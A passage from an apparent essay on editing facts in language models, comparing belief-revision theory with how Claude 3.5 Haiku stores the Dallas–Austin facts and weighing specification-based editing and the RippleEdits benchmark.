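The theory also explains why the reverse edit is ambiguous. To give up the derived belief, the first agent must remove at least one of the two beliefs in its base. Keeping as much as possible means removing only one, either "Dallas is in Texas" or "the capital of Texas is Austin", and logic doesn't favour either choice. Belief-base theories therefore add a rule for choosing, such as ranking beliefs by how firmly the agent holds them. An agent that holds beliefs about state capitals more firmly than beliefs about the locations of cities would give up "Dallas is in Texas".

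Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles the second agent on the Dallas prompt, because it has both a two-step route and a shortcut to "Austin". The comparison is loose, since the shortcut is a matter of degree and nobody has a list of the model's base. But it suggests why knowing which facts follow from others isn't enough to predict the result of an edit. The network can separately store a fact that also follows from others.

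### Stating what should change

One reply to Hase and colleagues is that a practical edit needs only a clear specification, not a general theory of rational belief. An engineer could specify that Dallas is in California, that all state capitals and the city's history stay the same, and that the model recomputes any answer that combines these facts. The capital of Dallas's state is then Sacramento, and the engineer doesn't have to ask which possible world is closest to ours. For the reverse edit, the engineer would state whether to move Dallas or replace the capital of Texas. RippleEdits already works roughly this way, since Cohen and colleagues wrote down which relations should change.

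This answers the objection for many ordinary edits. It works less well where the consequences are uncertain, because a specification for the new vertebrate would need a specific probability that it is venomous. Specifications also get long quickly. RippleEdits averages about 26 test questions for each edit to a popular subject, and these cover only facts within two steps of the edit.

A specification also doesn't make an edit succeed. In the experiment with the Bayesian model, the correct answers were fully defined, but the edited language model still got only 1% of the changed answers right. An engineer could try to edit every listed consequence directly, including "the capital of the state containing Dallas is Sacramento". This might deal with a shortcut without anyone finding it, but only for the questions on the list.
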